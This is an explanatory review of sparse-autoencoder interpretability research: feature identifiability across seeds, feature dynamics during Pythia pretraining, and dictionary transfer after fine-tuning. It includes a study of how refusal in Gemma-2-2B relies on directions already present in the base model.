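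Someone who has only one dictionary could use a classifier to predict which features are unlikely to reappear, although this would not make dictionaries agree. The classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, and 0.414, which is worse than guessing, when they did not. The test left out features that matched in some seeds but not others, which somewhat inflates these scores. The researchers have tested the classifier only on TopK SAEs.

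### When is a sparse description unique?

The examples so far are cases of non-identifiability, which means that the data and the training objective do not determine a single answer. Mathematicians studied this problem in dictionary learning long before SAEs existed. A basic condition uses the spark of a dictionary $D$, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (so that one of them is a combination of the others). If an activation is an exact combination of at most $m$ directions, that description is unique whenever

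$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2m,$$

as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains. To see why, suppose that $z$ and $z'$ both describe the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ nonzero entries. If $z$ and $z'$ differed, there would be a dependent set of at most $2m$ directions, which the condition rules out.

A dictionary that contains $v$, $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt{2}$ has a spark of at most 3, so it fails the condition for $m = 2$. That is why $10v$ has two descriptions in it.

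The condition makes the latent values unique for a given dictionary, but another dictionary may fit the data equally well. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* also reports an earlier result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique features, apart from their order and scale. The result must assume that the data contain many different combinations of features, because Delisle and Tan construct infinitely many error-free TopK SAEs for data that vary along one line. Real SAEs have substantial reconstruction error, so the result does not apply to them directly.

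*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) extends the theory to SAEs with errors. It first proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latent values, because for some dictionaries every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

Their positive result guarantees that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and latent values, up to order and sign, under three assumptions:

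1. Both SAEs have a reconstruction error of at most $\epsilon$ on almost every input, which is stricter than a low average error.
2. Latents that the data use are close to perpendicular. More precisely, take two independent inputs, and let $S$ be the set of latents active on either one. For any values $z$ on those latents,
$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert D_S z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$
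where $D_S$ contains their decoder directions and a smaller $\delta$ means that they are closer to perpendicular.
3. The data are varied enough. For example, no two latents may always be active together, and active latents must take a range of values.

The remaining differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The third assumption excludes the two-latent description of $10v$ because those latents are always active together. Absorption is harder to exclude, because a general latent and a more specific one can both satisfy the assumption even when the specific latent is active instead of the general one on some inputs.

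### Identifiable SAEs in practice

Nelson and colleagues change the TopK SAE in three ways to bring it closer to these assumptions. AbsTopK, a method from earlier work, keeps the $k$ values largest in absolute value, so a latent can be negative. An extra loss term pushes latents likely to be active together towards right angles with each other. A multistep encoder refines the latent values five times instead of computing them in one pass.

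On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, the three changes together raised the mean cosine between matched latents from 0.61 to almost 1. This comparison favours the new method, because values in the artificial data could be negative and an ordinary TopK latent cannot represent both signs. Results for layer 12 of Pythia-160M were less clear. In the table, code overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of latents active in each dictionary on the same token, after the two dictionaries are matched.

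| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of matched latents | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with the extra loss term | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative values gave the most agreement and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The extra loss term made the dictionary better suited to unique descriptions, and a separate search algorithm recovered more consistent latents from it (an overlap of 0.472, against 0.398 for AbsTopK). The SAE's own encoder did not benefit, but it did in the vision model DINOv2, where the overlap was 0.585 compared with 0.524.

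The multistep encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement. The theorem describes what happens as the error approaches zero, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that lower error at realistic levels needn't bring more agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, with different runs settling on different solutions even when a better one exists.

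### Replacing the encoder

An ordinary encoder has to compute latent values in one step, so even with a good dictionary it may choose poor ones. Those values then influence how training changes the dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder and search for the best values for each activation separately:

$$z(h) = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

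ConSDL uses sparse coding. It runs a standard algorithm for 30 steps to decide which latents should be active, then recalculates their values without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes, and updates the dictionary. A further loss term separates latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 known directions. It recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while ordinary SAEs did worse as the dictionary grew and the directions' frequencies became more uneven. The encoder caused only some of the SAEs' errors. With 3,072 equally common directions, searching for better latent values than the encoder's in a trained ReLU dictionary raised their correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. The same search made no difference for a TopK dictionary with 12,288 latents, which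 had learned mostly wrong directions.

On real activations, the gains were smaller. Across two language models (GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M) and two vision models, ConSDL reached a mean cosine of 0.84 between matched latents and a mean correlation of 0.78 between their values. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best type on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly makes latent values more consistent, since the directions in the best existing SAEs are already nearly as consistent.

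A training recipe can get a high agreement score by producing fewer distinct features, because duplicates make it easier to find a match. Without the term that separates similar latents, ConSDL's mean cosine for Pythia-160M rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but the dictionary contained about 3,200 near-duplicates instead of none.

ConSDL is much slower than a TopK SAE. For Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, training took about ten times as long per token, and computing latent values after training took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues have not tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

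Greater agreement between seeds also did not make features less dependent on dictionary width. In the vision model CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 latents had one latent for golden retrievers, while a dictionary with 12,288 latents had six related latents for features such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK dictionaries kept almost the same general latent at both widths, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. The wider dictionaries also allowed four times as many active latents, so width may not be the only reason for the split.

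Dorrell's theory may explain this. As with absorption, representing an activation with one latent that points straight at it has a smaller L1 penalty than splitting it between two. If the dictionary is wide enough, one optimal solution therefore has a separate latent for every data point. The theory assumes that the best latent values are always found, and ConSDL comes closer to this than an ordinary encoder does. ConSDL's retriever latents are often active together, so they are far from the solution with one latent per data point. But a method that gets closer to the optimum of an L1 objective may also split features more readily as the dictionary grows, even if every seed splits them the same way.

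## What happens to features while a language model is being pretrained?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features. During pretraining the model changes too, so anyone who follows a feature across checkpoints has to distinguish changes in the model from differences between dictionaries. Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, because their developers published 154 checkpoints of each one, from the random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. Each step updates the weights once, using about 2 million tokens.

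### Four ways to follow a feature

The simplest method is to train a new SAE on every checkpoint and then match the latents. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in *Features have life history. And we should care*. This method assumes that the matching rule can still match a feature across checkpoints despite the differences introduced by retraining the SAE.

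SAE-Track, the method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), starts each checkpoint's SAE from the trained weights of the previous SAE, so latents keep their numbers and don't need to be matched. This works only if activations change little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one update moves an activation by less than $\epsilon$ if the learning rate is below $\epsilon/(LG)$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how fast activations change with the weights. However, their later checkpoints are 5,000 updates apart, so the bound between them is $5{,}000\,\epsilon$. Inherited weights can also keep a latent the same after the model has changed, as probably happened in Borobia and colleagues' pruning study.

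A frozen dictionary keeps each feature's number and direction, but those directions may not suit another checkpoint from pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. An SAE trained on the final unembedding of Pythia-160M described that matrix well but failed on early checkpoints. The features may have been absent from those checkpoints, or they may have had different directions.

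The fourth design is a crosscoder, which learns from all the checkpoints at once. For a given token, let $h^{(t)}$ be the activation at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} h^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{(t)} = b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{(t)}.$$

Each latent has one value $z_i$ per token but a separate decoder vector $d_i^{(t)}$ at each checkpoint. The norm of that vector indicates how strong the feature is at that checkpoint, because the sparsity penalty shrinks the norm at checkpoints where the latent doesn't help with reconstruction. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as active at checkpoint $t$ only if $z_i\lVert d_i^{(t)}\rVert$ exceeds a threshold. The latent can therefore be active on fewer tokens at one checkpoint than at another, but it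 can't switch to different tokens.

A crosscoder thus assumes that a feature responds to much the same text throughout training, but this isn't always true. One of Xu and colleagues' latents responded to the word "firm" in every sense at step 0, but only to companies, such as law firms, by the end of training. A crosscoder might represent this change as one feature decaying and another emerging.

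### How much of the change belongs to the model?

Suppose researchers train two SAEs with different seeds on the checkpoint at step 50,000, and 60% of the first SAE's features have a match in the second. They then train an SAE with a third seed on the checkpoint at step 100,000, and 45% of the first SAE's features have a match in it. Although 55% now have no match, 40% had none even when the model was the same, so features that the model lost or changed need to account for only the remaining 15 percentage points.

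If a feature's chance of being lost doesn't depend on how easily a new dictionary finds it, then 45/60, or 75%, of the features survived. The experiment can't test this assumption, because the 40% of features that the second seed missed could all still be in the model at step 100,000, or all be gone.

The later checkpoint needs its own baseline, because if two seeds agreed on only 45% of features at step 100,000, the whole drop might come from activations that are harder to describe consistently. SAEs that start from the same weights would have a higher baseline, and a baseline of 90% would leave 45 points to explain instead of 15.

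### Directions keep moving after meanings settle

Xu and colleagues mainly studied layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 to 15 million. They distinguish token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, such as one for user authentication that responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". Many token-level features exist at step 0 and stay the same. Other latents start as noise and come to represent a word or a concept, and some change meaning.

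To measure when a feature forms, Xu and colleagues take the 25 contexts that activate it most strongly at the end of training. They then compare the model's activations on those contexts at every earlier checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_{\text{random}}).$$

The first term is the average cosine similarity between activations on the feature's contexts, and the second is the average for unrelated contexts. Token-level features score highly from the start, while concept-level features start low, rise gradually and level off. Part of this rise may come from the method, because the final checkpoint is used to choose each feature's contexts. For the same reason, the measure can't detect a feature that was clear early in training and later vanished.

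The decoder directions go through three similar phases. A direction's cosine with its final position is low at first, then climbs quickly, and finally levels off near 1. Many directions keep moving after their features have acquired their final meaning. Such a feature could seem to disappear between two checkpoints under the direction test, even though it responds to the same kind of text in both.

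Xu and colleagues checked whether the order of training produced this pattern by starting from the final SAE and working backwards. The results were much the same, so early SAEs don't simply use up the latents that later features need. But in both versions, each SAE starts from the previous one's weights. Over more than 50 rounds of further training, the directions could move somewhat even if the model never changed. Repeating the rounds on a single checkpoint would measure this effect. The tracking also became unreliable early in the training of one GPT-2 model, when nearly all activations pointed the same way.

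### When features emerge and how long they last

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints, using 800 million tokens of text. Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features exist in the randomly initialized network, suddenly weaken and recover around step 128, and then gradually decay. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times.

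Simple features tend to appear before complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appear mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 emergent features, however, the correlation between when a feature peaked and how complex a language model rated it was only 0.31.

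Most emergent features last nearly as long as they could. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the share of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and most lifetimes are above 60%. A feature that emerges at step 1,000 and never disappears has a lifetime of 66%, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from that step or later. However, a feature's directions before and after step 1,000 are almost at right angles, and its direction keeps rotating more slowly afterwards. The crosscoder started with identical directions for every checkpoint, so the sharp turn can't come from its starting weights.

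Decoder norms seem to be a reasonable measure of a feature's strength. Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active, and the probes' errors tended to be lower when decoder norms were higher (average correlation −0.87). Persistence is harder to check because a crosscoder has a limited number of latents, which favours features that are useful at many checkpoints, so it may miss some brief ones. Ge and colleagues argue that merging unrelated features would make reconstruction worse, and they rarely saw one feature split into several.

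Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when features start to affect the model's behaviour. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They then estimated how much ablating each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" over "the keys is". If $E_i^{(t)}$ is this effect at checkpoint $t$, the feature's relative effect is

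$$\frac{|E_i^{(t)}|}{\sum_s |E_i^{(s)}|}.$$

The table shows some features from Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

| Feature | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

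Early in pretraining, the important features often respond to particular words or parts of words. Later ones more often represent a grammatical category. Of the 100 features with the largest effects, most mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many mattered at only one of these checkpoints, even though accuracy hardly changed between them. In BLOOM, shared features replaced separate ones for individual languages, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

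A feature with a relative effect near zero may still be present in the model. At 4 billion tokens, the model may well have represented prepositions without using them to choose a verb form. Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign, so a feature that first hinders the correct answer and later helps it can look shared. Three checkpoints give only rough dates for these changes. Pythia reaches 4 billion tokens at about step 2,000, so a feature that matters only at that checkpoint could have lost its importance at any point in the remaining 98% of training. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

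### The life-history study

Stecher and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between consecutive checkpoints by the correlation of their activity over 20,000 tokens, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as persistent if it had an unbroken chain of matches through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features and Pythia-410M had 49.

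In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 features were already present at step 1,000. The definition explains part of this, since a feature has to appear by step 40,000 to be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also report that all the features found at all six checkpoints were present at step 1,000, and treat this as a stronger sign of early commitment. But this is true by definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

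They also report that the number of new features per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1% of training. This figure is seriously confounded by differences between independently trained SAEs. Suppose that any two such SAEs leave 1,000 latents unmatched even on the same model. This would look like one new feature per step between steps 0 and 1,000, and one every nine steps between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The rate would fall ninefold without any change in the model. However, the number of tokens on which new features were active also fell, from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second. Much of the slowdown is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

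Features active on a wide range of tokens survived much more often. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Rarely active features also match poorly between seeds, so interpreting this gap also requires a baseline from matching features between seeds. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on at most about 256,000 tokens, far fewer than the 1.5 million in Borobia and colleagues' study, where almost no features matched between seeds. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with other seeds, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but this doesn't show that the same features persisted each time.

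Stecher and colleagues used ablation to test whether persistence matters to the model. They removed a whole group of features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in prediction loss, in nats. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of broad but short-lived features, which cover the activity of at least ten other features but have matches at fewer than four checkpoints, and of narrow features, which cover no others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

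| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but short-lived | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the persistent features clearly matter more than the other two groups. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the first two groups overlap widely. Stecher and colleagues report a roughly 91-fold gap there between persistent and narrow features, but that ratio means little because the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero.

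In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the increase in loss from removing persistent features comes from those that are hard to interpret. Removing the 19 persistent features with unclear labels, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which include features for discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001. The test therefore gives no evidence that the persistent features with recognisable meanings are especially important.

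In a second test, Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder direction of each persistent feature in the final SAE with that of its match at step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features. They conclude that most of a feature's importance comes from how its direction changes after step 1,000. But any badly wrong direction, such as one from an unrelated latent, would also raise the loss. Repeating the test with directions from another SAE trained on the final checkpoint would show how much of the increase comes from switching SAEs.

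One layer of Pythia-160M, the last (layer 11), had no persistent features. Its number of active latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and training the SAE on ten times as much data made almost no difference. The variance of the layer's activations also shrank to far fewer dimensions, so retraining the SAE can't alone explain the collapse. However, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average, so the SAE is weak evidence that the model lost its features. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on every layer of the same model and report similar reconstruction quality for all of them, although they averaged over 32 checkpoints, which could hide a failure late in training.

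### The choice of checkpoints

A study by He and colleagues shows that the checkpoints used to train a crosscoder can determine which patterns of feature change it finds. They trained crosscoders on the rows of the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each feature is therefore a direction shared by several tokens' rows, and the analysis needs no text. They classified features by their decoder norms across checkpoints. Early-decaying features have large norms near the start and smaller ones later, late-emerging features do the opposite, and persistent features have large norms throughout.

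In a crosscoder trained on 32 Pythia-1B checkpoints from step 0 onwards, 24.1% of the features counted as early-decaying. In one trained on 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, only 0.02% did. When He and colleagues reclassified the first crosscoder's features using only step 256 onwards, 25.4% still counted as early-decaying. Including the early checkpoints therefore changed which features the crosscoder learned, as well as how much of their history could be observed.

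This may explain a difference between model families. The OLMo-2-7B crosscoder had few early-decaying features, possibly because its first checkpoint is from step 150. The choice of checkpoints may also affect Ge and colleagues' initialization features, since 11 of their 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000. However, Ge and colleagues used activations, so He and colleagues' percentages don't carry over directly.

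Width and sparsity also change the proportions. The fits with sparsity weights above 0.3 used an extra loss term for inactive latents.

| Model | Width | Sparsity weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
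| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |

Changing only the seed moved these shares by about one percentage point, so someone who retrained the crosscoder with several seeds might mistake the consistent result for a fact about the model. But changing the sparsity weight changed the result for the same model from almost no persistent features to mostly persistent ones.

### Where the designs agree

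The timing of the main change is much more robust than the proportions. He and colleagues combined six measures of how much features change between checkpoints, and in 20 of their 21 Pythia crosscoders the change was greatest between steps 512 and 1,600. Ge and colleagues' turning point at step 1,000 falls inside this window. In Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia model, accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between about steps 64 and 2,000. Stecher and colleagues' results also fit this timing, but they had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. He and colleagues also tracked the main directions of the unembedding without any dictionary, and these moved most between steps 128 and 512, so a large early change in Pythia is not an artefact of sparse dictionaries.

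The evidence that other models change in the same way is less clear. For OLMo-2-7B, the greatest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the way through its main training phase, but it did not stand out from chance ($p = 0.12$). Pythia's window also contains step 1,430, where the learning rate stops rising. To test whether that matters, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the time over which the learning rate rose did not change when the unembedding's features peaked. Raising the learning rate of the unembedding alone made them peak earlier, and two successive fourfold increases moved the median from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. Each setting was run only once.

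Feature directions keep changing after step 1,000 in SAE-Track, the crosscoders and the independent SAEs. Stecher and colleagues found that persistent features' directions at step 1,000 had almost no similarity to their final directions, but grew more similar at later checkpoints. Inherited weights can't explain this, because each SAE was trained separately. There is weaker evidence that the inputs that trigger a feature settle before its direction does. Stecher and colleagues selected features whose activity stayed correlated, and a crosscoder gives each latent one pattern of activity for all checkpoints. Only SAE-Track lets both the inputs and the direction change freely, and there people judged whether a feature's meaning had settled by reading its strongest examples.

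When a feature seems to emerge also depends on whether it is measured in the model's activations or its output. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe on the last hidden state could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. He et al. attribute such gaps partly to the unembedding, which is still learning to map the information in the hidden states to the right output. Bayazit et al. measure a feature by its effect on the output, so they may date it later than Ge et al., who measure its strength in the activations.

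## Do features survive fine-tuning and other later training?

Language models in use have usually had further training after pretraining, for instance to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The available SAE often comes from an earlier checkpoint, because training a new one for every version takes a lot of compute. Before applying the old SAE to the new model, one needs to know whether it still reconstructs the activations and whether its latents still respond to the same inputs. Whether an SAE trained from scratch on the new model would contain the same features is a separate question, and the answers to these three questions can differ.

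### Reconstruction with a frozen dictionary

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that a frozen dictionary usually still works when moved between a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and a chat model fine-tuned from it. The exceptions were the first Gemma 2B model and the small share of activations (under 1%) with unusually large norms, such as those at the start-of-text token.

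In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. Switching from pretraining text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The frozen base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though the chat-model SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. There was almost no loss for the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

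### The same text, different latents

A dictionary can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well by using different latents than before. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used 50 training examples and the others used 2,000 each. Chopra ran the same test texts through the original and fine-tuned models and applied frozen dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, to the activations. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, both for activations and for latent values in the widest dictionary (262,144 latents).

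| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 13 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The activations barely seem to move, while the latents change a lot. Dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents showed the same pattern.

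A high cosine between activations is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because residual stream vectors often share a large common component. Suppose that this component has length 10 and that the part specific to each token has length 2. If fine-tuning replaced the token-specific part with a perpendicular one, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 2^2} = 0.96.$$

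An SAE can put the common component into its decoder bias, so its latents mainly represent the token-specific part. In this example, their cosine could fall to zero.

The latents can also exaggerate a change. If a latent is just above its threshold, a tiny shift can switch it off, and in a very wide dictionary a close neighbour may take its place. Chopra did not test how much the latents would change after a random shift of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects a change in meaning. The lower values at layer 22 are also partly due to larger shifts in the activations. For the inference task, the activation cosine was 0.960 at layer 22 and 0.996 at layer 7.

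Chopra also looked for affected features by shifting the original activations along the main directions of change and recording which latents switched on or off. For the refusal task, this identified 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which Chopra takes as a sign that safety training acts unusually early in the network. However, the analysis kept ten features for every direction that disrupted unusually many latents, so the totals show only that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

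Galichin and colleagues found similar changes by comparing which latents were active in the base and chat models. On tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9 (13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer), the Jaccard overlap between the active latents was only 0.1 to 0.5. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active and does not need to create new ones.

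Low overlap could also mean that the dictionary describes the new activations badly. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues divided the SAE's error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, and got ratios of 0.3 to 0.7. A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. This test is easy to pass on tokens chosen because the two activations are far apart. For unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is 0.2, so a ratio of 0.5 means an error of 10% of the squared length. With a cosine of 0.5, the same ratio means an error of 50%.

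### Refusal from existing directions

The best evidence for feature drift comes from a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues estimated this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then applied the base dictionary to the chat model's activations and, separately, to the base model's. In each case, they picked the latents whose values rose most on harmful instructions and combined their decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction.

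The two sets of 64 latents shared only five. The combination chosen from the chat model had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the one chosen from the base model had 0.34. Removing the chat-model combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the base-model combination reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-model combination made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base-model combination made it refuse fewer than 5%.

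Refusal in the chat model therefore depends partly on directions that the base dictionary already contained, and those directions respond much more to harmful requests after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also have added something new, because a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the difference between the two sets of latents may come from the prompt format, which differed between the models because a base model has no chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply).

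### Adapting the dictionary

When a frozen dictionary no longer fits, continuing to train it on the new model can take very little data. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, adapting a dictionary for Mistral-7B with 5 million chat activations gave about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality as training one from scratch on 800 million tokens.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested whether adaptation also restores the usefulness of individual latents. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens generated by the model's previous version. A control model received the same amount of training on real text, so any difference between the two comes from the synthetic data rather than the extra training. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text (higher means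 worse prediction) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

In Pythia, the frozen dictionary's reconstructions grew steadily worse relative to the control. In Gemma, they stayed nearly stable at the early layer and worsened most at the late one. Adapting the dictionary to each generation removed most of these gaps.

Gupte and colleagues use a simplified autoencoder without sparsity to explain why. Such an autoencoder keeps the few perpendicular directions with the most variance and discards the rest. Let $P_0$ project onto the directions that were best for the original model, $P_t$ onto those that are best now, and let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance of the new activations. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

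$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

If the activations have two dimensions with variances of 4 and 1, the best single direction leaves an error of 1. If training then rotates the activations by 30 degrees, keeping the old direction adds $(4-1)\sin^2 30° = 0.75$ to the error, and adaptation removes this increase completely. If only the variances change and the best direction stays the same, the old direction still gives the lowest possible error.

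Single latents did not recover as well as reconstruction did. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic, and gave each classifier either all the latents or only the one, two or five most relevant. For Pythia, classifiers with all the latents did about as well as on the control. Classifiers with only a few latents did worse, especially those with one, and adapting the dictionary did not fix this. The information was still available but had spread over more latents. Gemma showed no such lasting loss. Ablating latents gave mixed results for both models.

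The simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. If $W$ contains its directions and $Q$ is any rotation, replacing $W$ with $WQ$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because

$$WQ(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}.$$

The latents, however, change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. After a 45-degree rotation, a concept that one latent carried alone is split equally between two, and each also carries part of something else. A classifier has to read both latents to undo the rotation. A real SAE's sparsity rule favours some rotations over others, so this example shows only what is possible.

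It is also unclear whether the change is in Pythia itself or only in the adapted dictionary, because Gupte and colleagues did not train an SAE from scratch on the later generations. Such an SAE might have had a single latent for the same concept. They also trained only one series of models per condition, and training on purely synthetic data is a harsher test than most real training.

### Why adapted latents keep their numbers

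*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* compares language models with versions that also take images. It adapts public dictionaries for the language models by continuing to train them on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. Between two such runs for PaliGemma 2, latents with the same index had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. Between the original dictionary and the adapted one, none of the nearly 426,000 latents moved to another index. The study classifies 96.4% of them as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new.

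The shared starting point explains the alignment. Random starting weights produce latents in an arbitrary order, but training from an existing dictionary starts with that dictionary's order and changes the weights in small steps. To trade places, two latents would have to pass through intermediate directions that reconstruct the activations badly, and the training objective doesn't push them there.

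Two latents with the same number therefore began as the same latent, but they may no longer represent the same feature. An unchanged decoder direction also does not prove that the model still uses it. An inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training has almost no effect on its decoder direction. A latent that the new model never activates could keep its original direction and be counted as preserved.

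Rotation is also an ambiguous sign that multimodal training changed a feature. To find changed features, the study starts with the quarter of latents that rotated most, which for PaliGemma 2 means those with a cosine below 0.881 with their original direction. But in the eight layers that the study retrained with another seed, about 16% of latents had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs, so training noise could account for a good part of the rotated quarter. Training the original dictionary further on the original language model would show how much rotation occurs without multimodal training.

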